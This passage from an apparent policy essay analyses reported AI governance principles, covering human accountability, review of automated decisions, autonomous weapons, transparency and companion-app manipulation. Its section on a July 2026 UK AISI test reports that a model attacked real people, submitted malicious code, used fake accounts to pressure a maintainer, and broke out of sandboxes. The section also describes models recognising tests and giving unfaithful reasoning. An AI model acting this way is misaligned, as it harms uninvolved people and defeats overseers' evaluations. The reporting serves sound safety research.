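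The secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third with a similar model could probably do the same and might not warn anyone. The episode also shows how hard it would be to draw a red line around attacks on critical systems. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption is dangerous if misused, but a ban on building one would have left people relying on flawed cryptography without knowing it.

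### The costs of waiting

If a new drug would save 10,000 people a year, delaying it by 90 days would lead to about 2,500 more deaths. The number of deaths from a delay could be lower, because new drugs have to go through clinical trials, and if hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, getting another one three months later makes little difference. The number could also be much higher if AI would eventually cure most diseases. About 170,000 people die every day worldwide. If we make the extreme assumption that advanced AI would one day prevent all of those deaths, and a delay postponed that day by 90 days, about 15 million more people would die.

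Those 15 million people are roughly 0.2% of everyone alive. Counting only the lives of people alive today, even a wait that led to this many deaths would be worth it if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. For the single drug, a reduction of about one in three million would be enough. Nobody can measure changes in the risk this precisely, but the comparison helps explain why people disagree. Those who think there is a real chance of extinction, and that three months of testing would reduce it noticeably, should accept the wait, while those who think AI could never cause extinction, or that the testers would learn nothing useful in three months, will see no benefit to weigh against the deaths.

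The other main objection is that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. If American companies were only a few months ahead, waiting 60 to 90 days with each much stronger model could use up most of their lead. The cryptographic weaknesses show why a lead matters. American companies found them first and reported them, so the US and British governments could start protecting their networks. If a hostile government had found them first, it might have used them to read other countries' secrets.

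But a lead is much less valuable if the leading company can't control what it has built. A country that rushed to finish a model that ignored its instructions would not gain power over its rivals, and might be the first to be harmed. The argument about China is therefore strongest for models that people can control but might misuse, and weakest for models they might not be able to control. It also supports pacing that includes China, which is why the employees' request for an international effort matters. Without some way to check what Chinese developers are doing, an American company that waits 90 days has to trust that they are not using the time to catch up.

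## Accountable power and decisions that must stay human

When Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses, they chose which government to tell first and how much to tell the public. They may have chosen well, but most of the people whose data was at risk had no say. Two of the headline principles deal with this kind of power. One is that power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable. The other is that human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate.

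Both headings appear in Thesis9's list, and larger outlets paraphrase them in similar terms. There is less evidence for what they mean in practice. Faisal reports that, according to the five-page document, only a human may decide to kill or convict a person, or to withhold care or liberty. Thesis9 also lists a right to appeal to a human, citing Politico. Journalists have also reported that, according to the document, technical power gives no one a right to govern, and the human role in the gravest decisions should be more than a formality. Ditchley's announcement contains none of these points, so their exact wording is uncertain.

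### Power and the right to govern

Constantin says the heading on power is about power over AI, while Faisal says it means that no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI. A company has power over AI when it decides what its models may do. A president who uses a model to spy on political opponents gains power through AI, even if someone else built and thoroughly tested the model, so safety rules for developers would do little to prevent this.

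The reported line about governing is easiest to apply where a company does a government's work. For example, a ministry might pay a company to run an AI system that decides claims for disability benefit. If the company updates the model, the system might start to reject more claims from people with mental illness. Parliament would not have voted for this change, and the company may not have noticed it. To comply with the principle, ministers would have to publish the rules on who qualifies, approve any update that changes the results, and let an independent auditor inspect the decisions. They would also need to be able to change supplier, which may be the hardest part because a ministry that can't pay benefits without one company's system has little power over that company.

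AI could also weaken an older check on power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, a small group could seize or keep power without their cooperation. One precaution is to check that a model has no secret loyalty to the people who trained it. This risk is a good reason to apply the principle to both governments and company executives.

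Governments can check powerful companies, but they can abuse power too. In *Why we need to talk about power*, written a month before the Principles appeared, Killock (2026) argues that concentrated corporate power "works to ensure it is not held accountable". Killock runs the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group. He also warns that answering corporate power only with state power risks merging the two, and asks what a future far-right government might do with existing British powers to restrict online content or read private messages. His remedies include breaking up technology monopolies, enforcing competition and data protection law, and investing in open-source alternatives, whose code anyone can use and change.

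For frontier AI, some of these remedies carry risks. Open-source models spread power more widely, but criminals can download them and remove their safeguards. Breaking up a large developer might leave several smaller ones racing each other. Enforcing competition and data protection law is less risky. It also lets someone outside the company demand information and impose a penalty, and power is hardly accountable without both.

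### Accountability and control

According to Constantin, the King urged AI leaders in September to keep the technology under human control. The heading published in December is a promise only that somebody will be accountable, and The Straits Times likewise describes people keeping responsibility for the most serious decisions. ABC News's version, that humans will always be in control, would be a much stronger promise.

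Requiring a human to approve every action can reduce safety without making anyone more responsible. A warship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a sailor who had to approve each shot could be too late. The captain can still decide when to switch the system on and which area it covers, and can answer for those choices.

Holding people accountable for systems they don't control can be unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company could nominally satisfy the heading by making a junior employee accountable for a system that the employee can't inspect or switch off. It would be better to hold the company's directors accountable, because they chose the system.

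Accountability is also weakest in the most extreme cases. It mostly works after the event, through dismissal, compensation or prison, and expecting these penalties makes people more careful beforehand. None of this would help if an AI system escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, the danger Andy Burnham described to a parliamentary committee that week. If everyone were dead, nobody could hold the developer to account. When the stakes are this high, people need control before anything goes wrong.

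Sir John Lazar's statement for the Ditchley Foundation called for clarity about who is accountable and for people to be "equipped to intervene when things go wrong". The Ministry of Defence's principles already required both accountability for what AI systems do and "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised", according to *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a post from RTAU, a government unit on responsible technology. *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide from a military ethics project, treats responsibility and control as separate problems and says the limits of control are challenging to determine. The Dumfries House heading would be stronger if it also named control.

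### Time, information and authority

If the gravest decisions must stay with people, and the human part must be more than a formality, then how people review a machine's recommendations matters. An official who must approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, even without breaks. That is enough time to read a name, a recommendation and perhaps a sentence of explanation, but not a medical file.

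Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a ProPublica investigation, that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim in a system that used software to flag claims for rejection. Cigna disputed the report and said the process did not deny anyone care, because patients had already had the treatment. Either way, patients could learn very little from a doctor's signature about whether a doctor had considered their case.

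Meaningful human review means review by someone with the time, information and authority to decide differently from the machine. If each case takes ten minutes, one official can review 48 a day, so reviewing 1,000 cases in a day takes about 21 officials. An organisation that bought the system to save money may not want to hire that many. It could concentrate on the recommendations that would hurt someone. If 100 of the 1,000 are refusals, just over two officials could give each refusal ten minutes that day. This approach fits the reported clause, which is about denying care, not granting it. It works less well when treatment is scarce, because giving a place to one patient may take it from another whose case nobody has reviewed.

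Having time to review a case does little good without the right information. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. The software, which wasn't AI, was faulty and showed shortfalls that didn't exist. People made every decision to prosecute and convict, but defendants couldn't get evidence of the faults, and the courts presumed that the computer was working properly. A reviewer therefore needs to see the original evidence as well as the machine's summary, and to know how often the machine is wrong in similar cases.

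Officials' authority depends partly on what happens to them when they disagree with an AI recommendation. If they must write a page to reject it but only click a button to accept it, they will accept more recommendations. They will also accept more if their manager counts rejections as delays.

Review can also introduce new errors. Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of its 1,000 recommendations. If an official catches half of these errors but overturns 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, the review removes 25 errors and adds 19. That leaves 44 errors, only six fewer than before, which might not justify the official's salary.

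### How well reviewers catch errors

Experiments suggest that even skilled reviewers miss many machine errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all already trained in how to use AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group got correct advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

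These doctors had about twelve and a half minutes for each case, roughly 26 times as long as the official with 1,000 recommendations. They were also free to ignore the chatbot. However, the trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. Both groups had AI advice, so the result shows the harm done by bad advice compared with good advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

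Experienced professionals make fewer mistakes when an AI system gives them wrong advice, but they still make many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, and the researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46% of the time.

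Errors were much more common in both experiments than they would be in a good system, so the results could overstate how often such a system would mislead people. But a reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row may stop looking for mistakes. Which effect is larger will depend on the job.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can make things worse, because a government can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the human who oversees it. He proposes requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency could do this by adding known mistakes to officials' workloads and counting how many they catch. It could also ask officials to record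 their own judgment before they see the algorithm's output, although this takes longer. Requiring this evidence would make it possible to test whether an organisation meets the reported requirement that human decisions be more than a formality.

### The right to appeal to a human

Thesis 9 describes a right of appeal for the most serious decisions involving AI, in fields including health, justice, education and security. With a right of appeal, a machine could still make the original decision in thousands of cases, and a person would review only the ones that somebody challenged. That would take much less work than reviewing every case, and the person who appeals often knows facts that the machine missed.

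The weakness of relying on appeals is that most people don't appeal. KFF (2025), an American health research organisation, studied private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older people, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, but insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI played a part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figures don't show that four fifths of all refusals were mistakes. But many people with good cases probably never appealed.

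Before people can make good use of a right to appeal, they need to know that AI was involved, why it reached its decision and where to complain. The appeal must also be fast enough to matter. A patient who needs surgery this week gains little from a hearing next month, so a hospital might have to continue treatment until the hearing. In security cases, such as when the government stops someone from boarding a plane, it may refuse to give its reasons because they could reveal an informant. An independent judge could be allowed to see the secret evidence, although the traveller still couldn't respond to it directly.

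Individual appeals are also poor at correcting a fault that affects everyone. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams, an algorithm in England lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Examiners could have heard appeals one at a time, but the problem was the method. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days. Organisations that take the principle seriously would look for patterns in their appeals and correct the same mistake for people who never complained.

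### What UK and EU law requires

British law already gives people some of these rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rules on automated decisions with new ones that took effect in February 2026. They apply when an organisation uses personal data to make a significant decision, such as refusing someone a loan or a job, with "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

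The Act also made such decisions easier to automate. Previously, organisations could do this only in limited circumstances, such as with a person's explicit consent. They can now generally do it if they provide the safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The hospital that allocates scarce treatment would usually need either the patient's explicit consent, or both a reason of substantial public interest and a law or contract that supports the decision.

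These safeguards apply only if there is no meaningful human involvement, so an organisation could try to avoid them by adding a human reviewer. If 29 seconds of an official's attention counted as meaningful, the person affected would lose the Act's right to contest the decision. Ministers could close this gap by making regulations about what counts. The right of appeal reported from the Dumfries House document is broader, because it applies whenever AI is involved in one of the most consequential decisions.

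The EU puts more emphasis on system design. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each case, so an organisation could meet most of these requirements and still give its staff too much to review.

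Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, policing and decisions about public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Companies that endorsed the Principles could follow Article 14 early, which would be a good sign that they meant what they said about human accountability.

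### Autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI that armed forces use only for military purposes, although a decision to kill is the clearest example of ultimate stakes. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the attack. If Faisal's account of the document is right, the Principles rule out leaving a decision to kill to such a weapon. They would still allow a ship to shoot down missiles automatically, as long as it fired only at targets with nobody on board.

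The difficult cases are those where a person approves each attack but depends on a machine to find the target. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. His sources said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If Abraham's account is correct, human approval of each killing was hardly more than a formality.

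Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They gave a group of experts until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out what an international agreement might contain. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force when the Principles appeared.

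The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a rule it dislikes. In the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution supporting further talks. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and 15 abstained. But the Assembly's resolutions can't force a country to give up a weapon.

Diplomats also disagree about whether to require control. The experts' draft text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the US Defense Department's 2023 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who authorises a swarm of drones to attack any tank in an area for the next six hours has exercised judgement. If a school bus enters the area in the fifth hour, the commander also needs control, which requires a working radio link and someone watching who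 can call off the attack. An enemy can jam the radio, which is one reason armed forces want weapons that work without it. The Principles would be more useful to these talks if they specified which arrangement counts as a human decision.

### The November dispute over superintelligent AI

Nine days before the Principles appeared, AI leaders were arguing in public about a much larger transfer of power to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without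 naming Anthropic.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. Wang and Altman run competitors of Anthropic and had a commercial reason to sound more reassuring, although this doesn't make them wrong.

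The best argument for handing decisions to AI is that it may make fewer mistakes than people. If doctors misdiagnosed 5 patients in every 1,000 and an AI system misdiagnosed only 1, a health service that diagnosed 100,000 patients a year would make 400 more misdiagnoses if it relied on doctors alone. Some of those patients might die as a result. These error rates can be compared because doctors can usually find out later what was wrong with the patient.

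It works less well for governing. No later test can prove how much a country should have spent on pensions instead of schools, because people want different things. Many people also value governing themselves and would not give it up even to a ruler who made better decisions. This supports Amodei's distinction between a task and a government.

The distinction is harder to maintain over time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without a sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Each step might look like handing over a task. An AI system might first summarise evidence for ministers, then draft their policies, and later negotiate with other countries' AI systems too quickly for anyone to follow. By then, officials might no longer have the skills to take the work back.

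It also matters whether people could reverse the decision. A city that let AI drive its buses could hire drivers again if the system worked badly, but a superintelligent AI that controlled the police and the power supply could stop anyone from removing it. People would need very strong evidence that it shared their values before giving it that much power, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence. Supporters of a handover could reply that human leaders with powerful AI might also be dangerous, which is a reason to make those leaders more accountable but doesn't make an AI ruler safe.

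The heading on ultimate stakes would not settle this dispute. A minister who signed whatever a superintelligent AI recommended would still be accountable to voters. Under the reported requirement that human decisions be more than a formality, the minister would also have to be able to understand the advice and reject it. If the AI were far more intelligent than the minister, more time to review its advice might not be enough. The minister could ask a second AI to look for flaws in the advice, but if both systems had similar training, they might make the same mistakes.

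## Safe, honest and transparent by design

The headline principle that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design applies to everyday uses as well as to decisions with ultimate stakes. A minister taking advice from an AI system and a customer asking a chatbot about a refund both need an honest account of what the system knows and what it has done.

"By design" means that developers build these properties in while they train and test a system, instead of patching it after release. For example, a pharmacy chain that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines could design for safety by training it on reliable medical sources, rewarding it for sending urgent cases to a doctor, and having pharmacists test it before any customer uses it. If the chain instead released the chatbot quickly and blocked each dangerous answer after a complaint, a customer would have to receive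 bad advice before every repair. Blocking one wording of a question would also do little to prevent dangerous answers to other wordings.

The phrase "by design" suits a bridge better than an AI model. An engineer chooses every beam and can calculate the load it will bear. AI developers choose the training data and the behaviour they reward, but training then produces billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote or fully understands. Developers learn much of what they know about a model by testing it. They can't promise in advance how it will behave, but they can look for faults before release and change the training when they find one.

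KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* argues that almost any product could meet this principle, because nobody has said what the test is. That is a fair criticism of the heading. Journalists have reported only one practical implication that seems to fit under it, which concerns the manipulation of children and vulnerable adults. A company that wanted to be held to the principle could publish its own test and state which result would have stopped it from releasing the product.

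### Safety before and after release

Before releasing a model, frontier developers usually remove some dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and measure whether it could help with serious crimes. Staff and outside experts then try to get round the safeguards. Many developers also add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

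Classifiers can be part of a careful design, but they don't change the underlying model. If a classifier fails, users get the model's unfiltered output. Developers therefore need to know how a model behaves both with and without its classifiers.

Sir John Lazar told the Ditchley Foundation that it was up to engineers to turn the Principles into "responsible practice". He called for clear accountability at each stage, the means to intervene, and "testing, verifying, and monitoring systems as they evolve". For the pharmacy, accountability at each stage would mean naming one person responsible for the choice of model, another for the advice customers receive, and someone to decide what happens to customers' conversations when the chatbot is retired.

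The pharmacy would need to keep monitoring the chatbot because tests before release miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a test of 500 questions has about a 61% chance of finding none. If customers asked 50,000 questions a day, they would get about 50 dangerous answers daily. The developer might also update the underlying model, and the pharmacy's tests would then apply to a version that customers no longer used.

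To be able to intervene, the pharmacy would need a way to switch the chatbot off. It would also have to keep enough pharmacists to answer customers' questions while the chatbot was off, which is expensive.

### Mistakes and deception

A model is mistaken when it gives a false answer because it has learned something false or hasn't learned the truth. It deceives when it creates a false impression despite having the correct information. The pharmacy's chatbot would be mistaken if it said two medicines were safe to take together because its sources were out of date. Telling a customer that it had checked the latest guidance when it hadn't would be closer to deception.

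The two faults need different remedies. Better sources would correct the mistake about the medicines, but to stop a chatbot from claiming to have done work it hadn't done, developers have to change what training rewards.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common ways of scoring models encourage them to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing always scores better than admitting ignorance. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to admit ignorance. Changing the scoring this way is a good example of honesty by design.

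Researchers can separate dishonesty from ignorance by asking a model the same question twice. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that compare a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to say something else, for example when it has been given the job of defending a company. If the model answers correctly in the neutral setting and falsely under pressure, ignorance doesn't explain the false answer. Larger models had more factual knowledge but were not more honest. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but the method is still useful.

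### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from deception. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, and some models took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

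*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of the task and found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

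AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It has since applied safety by design to its tests by working on their security, reasoning that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct of the company's model, Mythos 5, "a severe form of dishonesty". Whether that is fair depends partly on what the model thought was real. If it had good reason to treat the maintainer as a character in a simulation, the fake accounts would look more like a bluff in a game. AISI said in its first report, in August, that it could not yet be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real.

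AISI's researchers then ran simulated copies of the original test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

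These results support Anthropic's harsh judgement, because if the model had simply been mistaken, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. But they aren't conclusive. The copies were simulations, so the model's conclusion about them was true, even if its reasons were bad. Its answer to a direct question also may not accurately reflect what drove its behaviour during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible because a model working for a real business could conclude, on equally weak grounds, that nothing it did was real. The researchers found similar results in models from Anthropic and other companies.

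Four other incidents look more like mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had in fact given them access. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

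Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows that monitoring depends on keeping extensive records and searching them thoroughly. The company first scanned about 141,000 test records and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of records that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the company found no further cases as severe.

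### Newer models and test awareness

Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's copies of the July test. Anthropic also tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, to see whether they would use files or login details from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

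However, the newer models also said more often that they were in a test. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

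The explanation matters because a test is useful only if it predicts what a model will do in real work. Suppose a model would misuse login details in 40% of real jobs, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misuse in only 1.6% of them. A much safer model that misused login details in 1.6% of all jobs, real or not, would get the same score. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is like the first model, but a low score alone can't rule that out.

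Testers could look only at the runs in which a model mentions no suspicion. With suspicion mentioned in 96% of runs, that leaves about 40 out of 1,000, too few to find rare behaviour. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Developers could easily make this worse by penalising a model during training whenever it mentions a test, because it might learn to stop writing the suspicion down while continuing to act on it.

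A better approach is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work whose records the tested models could not reliably tell apart from records of real use. AISI had used the method on three earlier Anthropic models and found no cases of research sabotage. It warned that the tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. Keeping tests realistic will also get harder as models get better at spotting small signs that a situation is artificial.

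Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem, because the model's actions have real consequences whatever it suspects. But some failures would be too harmful to discover after release, so developers will still need good tests beforehand.

### Three kinds of transparency

The pharmacy could be transparent by telling customers that they are talking to an AI, publishing the results of its safety tests, or explaining why the chatbot recommended one medicine over another. Each helps with a different problem. Customers who know that the chatbot isn't a pharmacist may check its advice, but they still need the test results to know how often the advice is wrong. EU and California law already require some of these disclosures.

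| Kind of transparency | EU law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they face an AI | A duty since August 2026, unless it is obvious | A duty since January 2026 for companion chatbots that could pass for human |
| Publishing safety reports | Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks and keep documents for regulators, but have no general duty to publish full reports | Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, and the largest must also publish a safety framework |
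| Explaining a particular output | People can ask for an explanation of some significant automated decisions | A similar duty starts in January 2027 |

The companies that took part in the Dumfries House talks therefore give up little by agreeing to tell users when AI is being used, at least in these places. An older California law has also banned secretly using a bot to sell something or influence a vote since 2019. A company that applied the strictest of these rules to customers everywhere would be doing more than the law requires.

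California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish safety reports that summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. Some secrecy is reasonable, because published test questions could end up in the next model's training data, making the test easier to recognise. But a developer could use these exceptions to hide an embarrassing result. An independent evaluator who has seen the full report could confirm that the public version isn't misleading.

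Explaining a particular output is the hardest of the three. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It might be acceptable to tell them how different data would have changed the result.

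That works for a credit score with a known formula. A chatbot can explain its own answer fluently, but the explanation is also generated text and may be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, did so only 25% of the time. Mythos 5's invalid justifications suggest that the problem remains. The pharmacy would do better to show the customer the passage in the official guidance that supports the advice, so that the customer can check it without trusting the chatbot.

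### Children and vulnerable adults

Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that the Dumfries House document says children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. Manipulating someone means influencing them in a way that bypasses their judgement. A chatbot can do this without saying anything false, for example by making a lonely teenager feel guilty about logging off.

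Many companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, earn more when people stay longer, so they have a commercial reason to discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular apps replied when users said goodbye, and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out. In experiments with adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Much of that extra activity came from curiosity and anger, so it doesn't show that people were enjoying themselves.

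Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most are not replacing human friends altogether.

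The survey can show that loneliness and AI friendship go together, but not that one causes the other. Talking to a chatbot every evening might leave less time for friends. Lonely people might be more likely to try a chatbot, and it might help them. Or something else, such as moving to a new school, might cause both. If lonely people seek out AI friends, banning the apps would leave them just as lonely and take away something they valued.

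Experiments can provide better evidence about cause, but they are difficult to run. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot for four weeks. People who used the chatbots more were lonelier at the end, but participants chose how much to use them, so it is still unclear whether heavier use caused the loneliness. Researchers could ask a random half of regular users to stop for a month and compare the two groups, though they would have to take care with anyone who relied on the chatbot for support.

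A survey of this size could also miss rare but serious harm. About 5,300 of Gallup's respondents had used AI as a companion. If the apps seriously harmed one user in 1,000, that would be about five of them, too few to change the averages. Among ten million users, the same rate would mean 10,000 people seriously harmed.

The best-known cases of severe harm involve Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Other families brought similar cases. The company agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. It had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations only in November 2025, years after launching the product, so this safeguard was not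 part of the original design.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). People tell a companion chatbot things they might not tell their family, and a new owner could use this information to influence them. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults who had confided in the chatbots get less protection, although some may be just as vulnerable.

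The law already covers part of this danger. Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours. The reminder is easy to add and may help some children, but a teenager can know that a chatbot isn't human and still be unable to stop using it.

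Companies could protect children better if they knew who was a child, but checking everyone's age means collecting identity documents or face scans. Relying on children to give their real age is unlikely to work, since nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey that OPB reported in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (October 2026). Vulnerable adults are even harder to identify, because no document shows that someone is recently bereaved or in the early stages of dementia, so the surest way to protect them is to remove manipulative features for everyone.

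## The environment and the physical world

A data centre can affect people who have never used AI, because it may draw on the same river and power lines as their homes. Two of the headline principles cover such effects: AI must serve human beings and the environment, and the Principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital.

It is unclear what serving the environment involves. In his statement for the Ditchley Foundation, Sir John Lazar took developing AI sustainably to mean not damaging the environment. No company could meet that standard if it were taken literally, since every data centre uses land, metal and electricity. A more workable reading is that companies should keep the damage low and be able to show that the benefits justify it. D'Cruz calls the Principles' approach "environmentally conscious", which is weaker still, because a company can be conscious of damage and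 cause it anyway.

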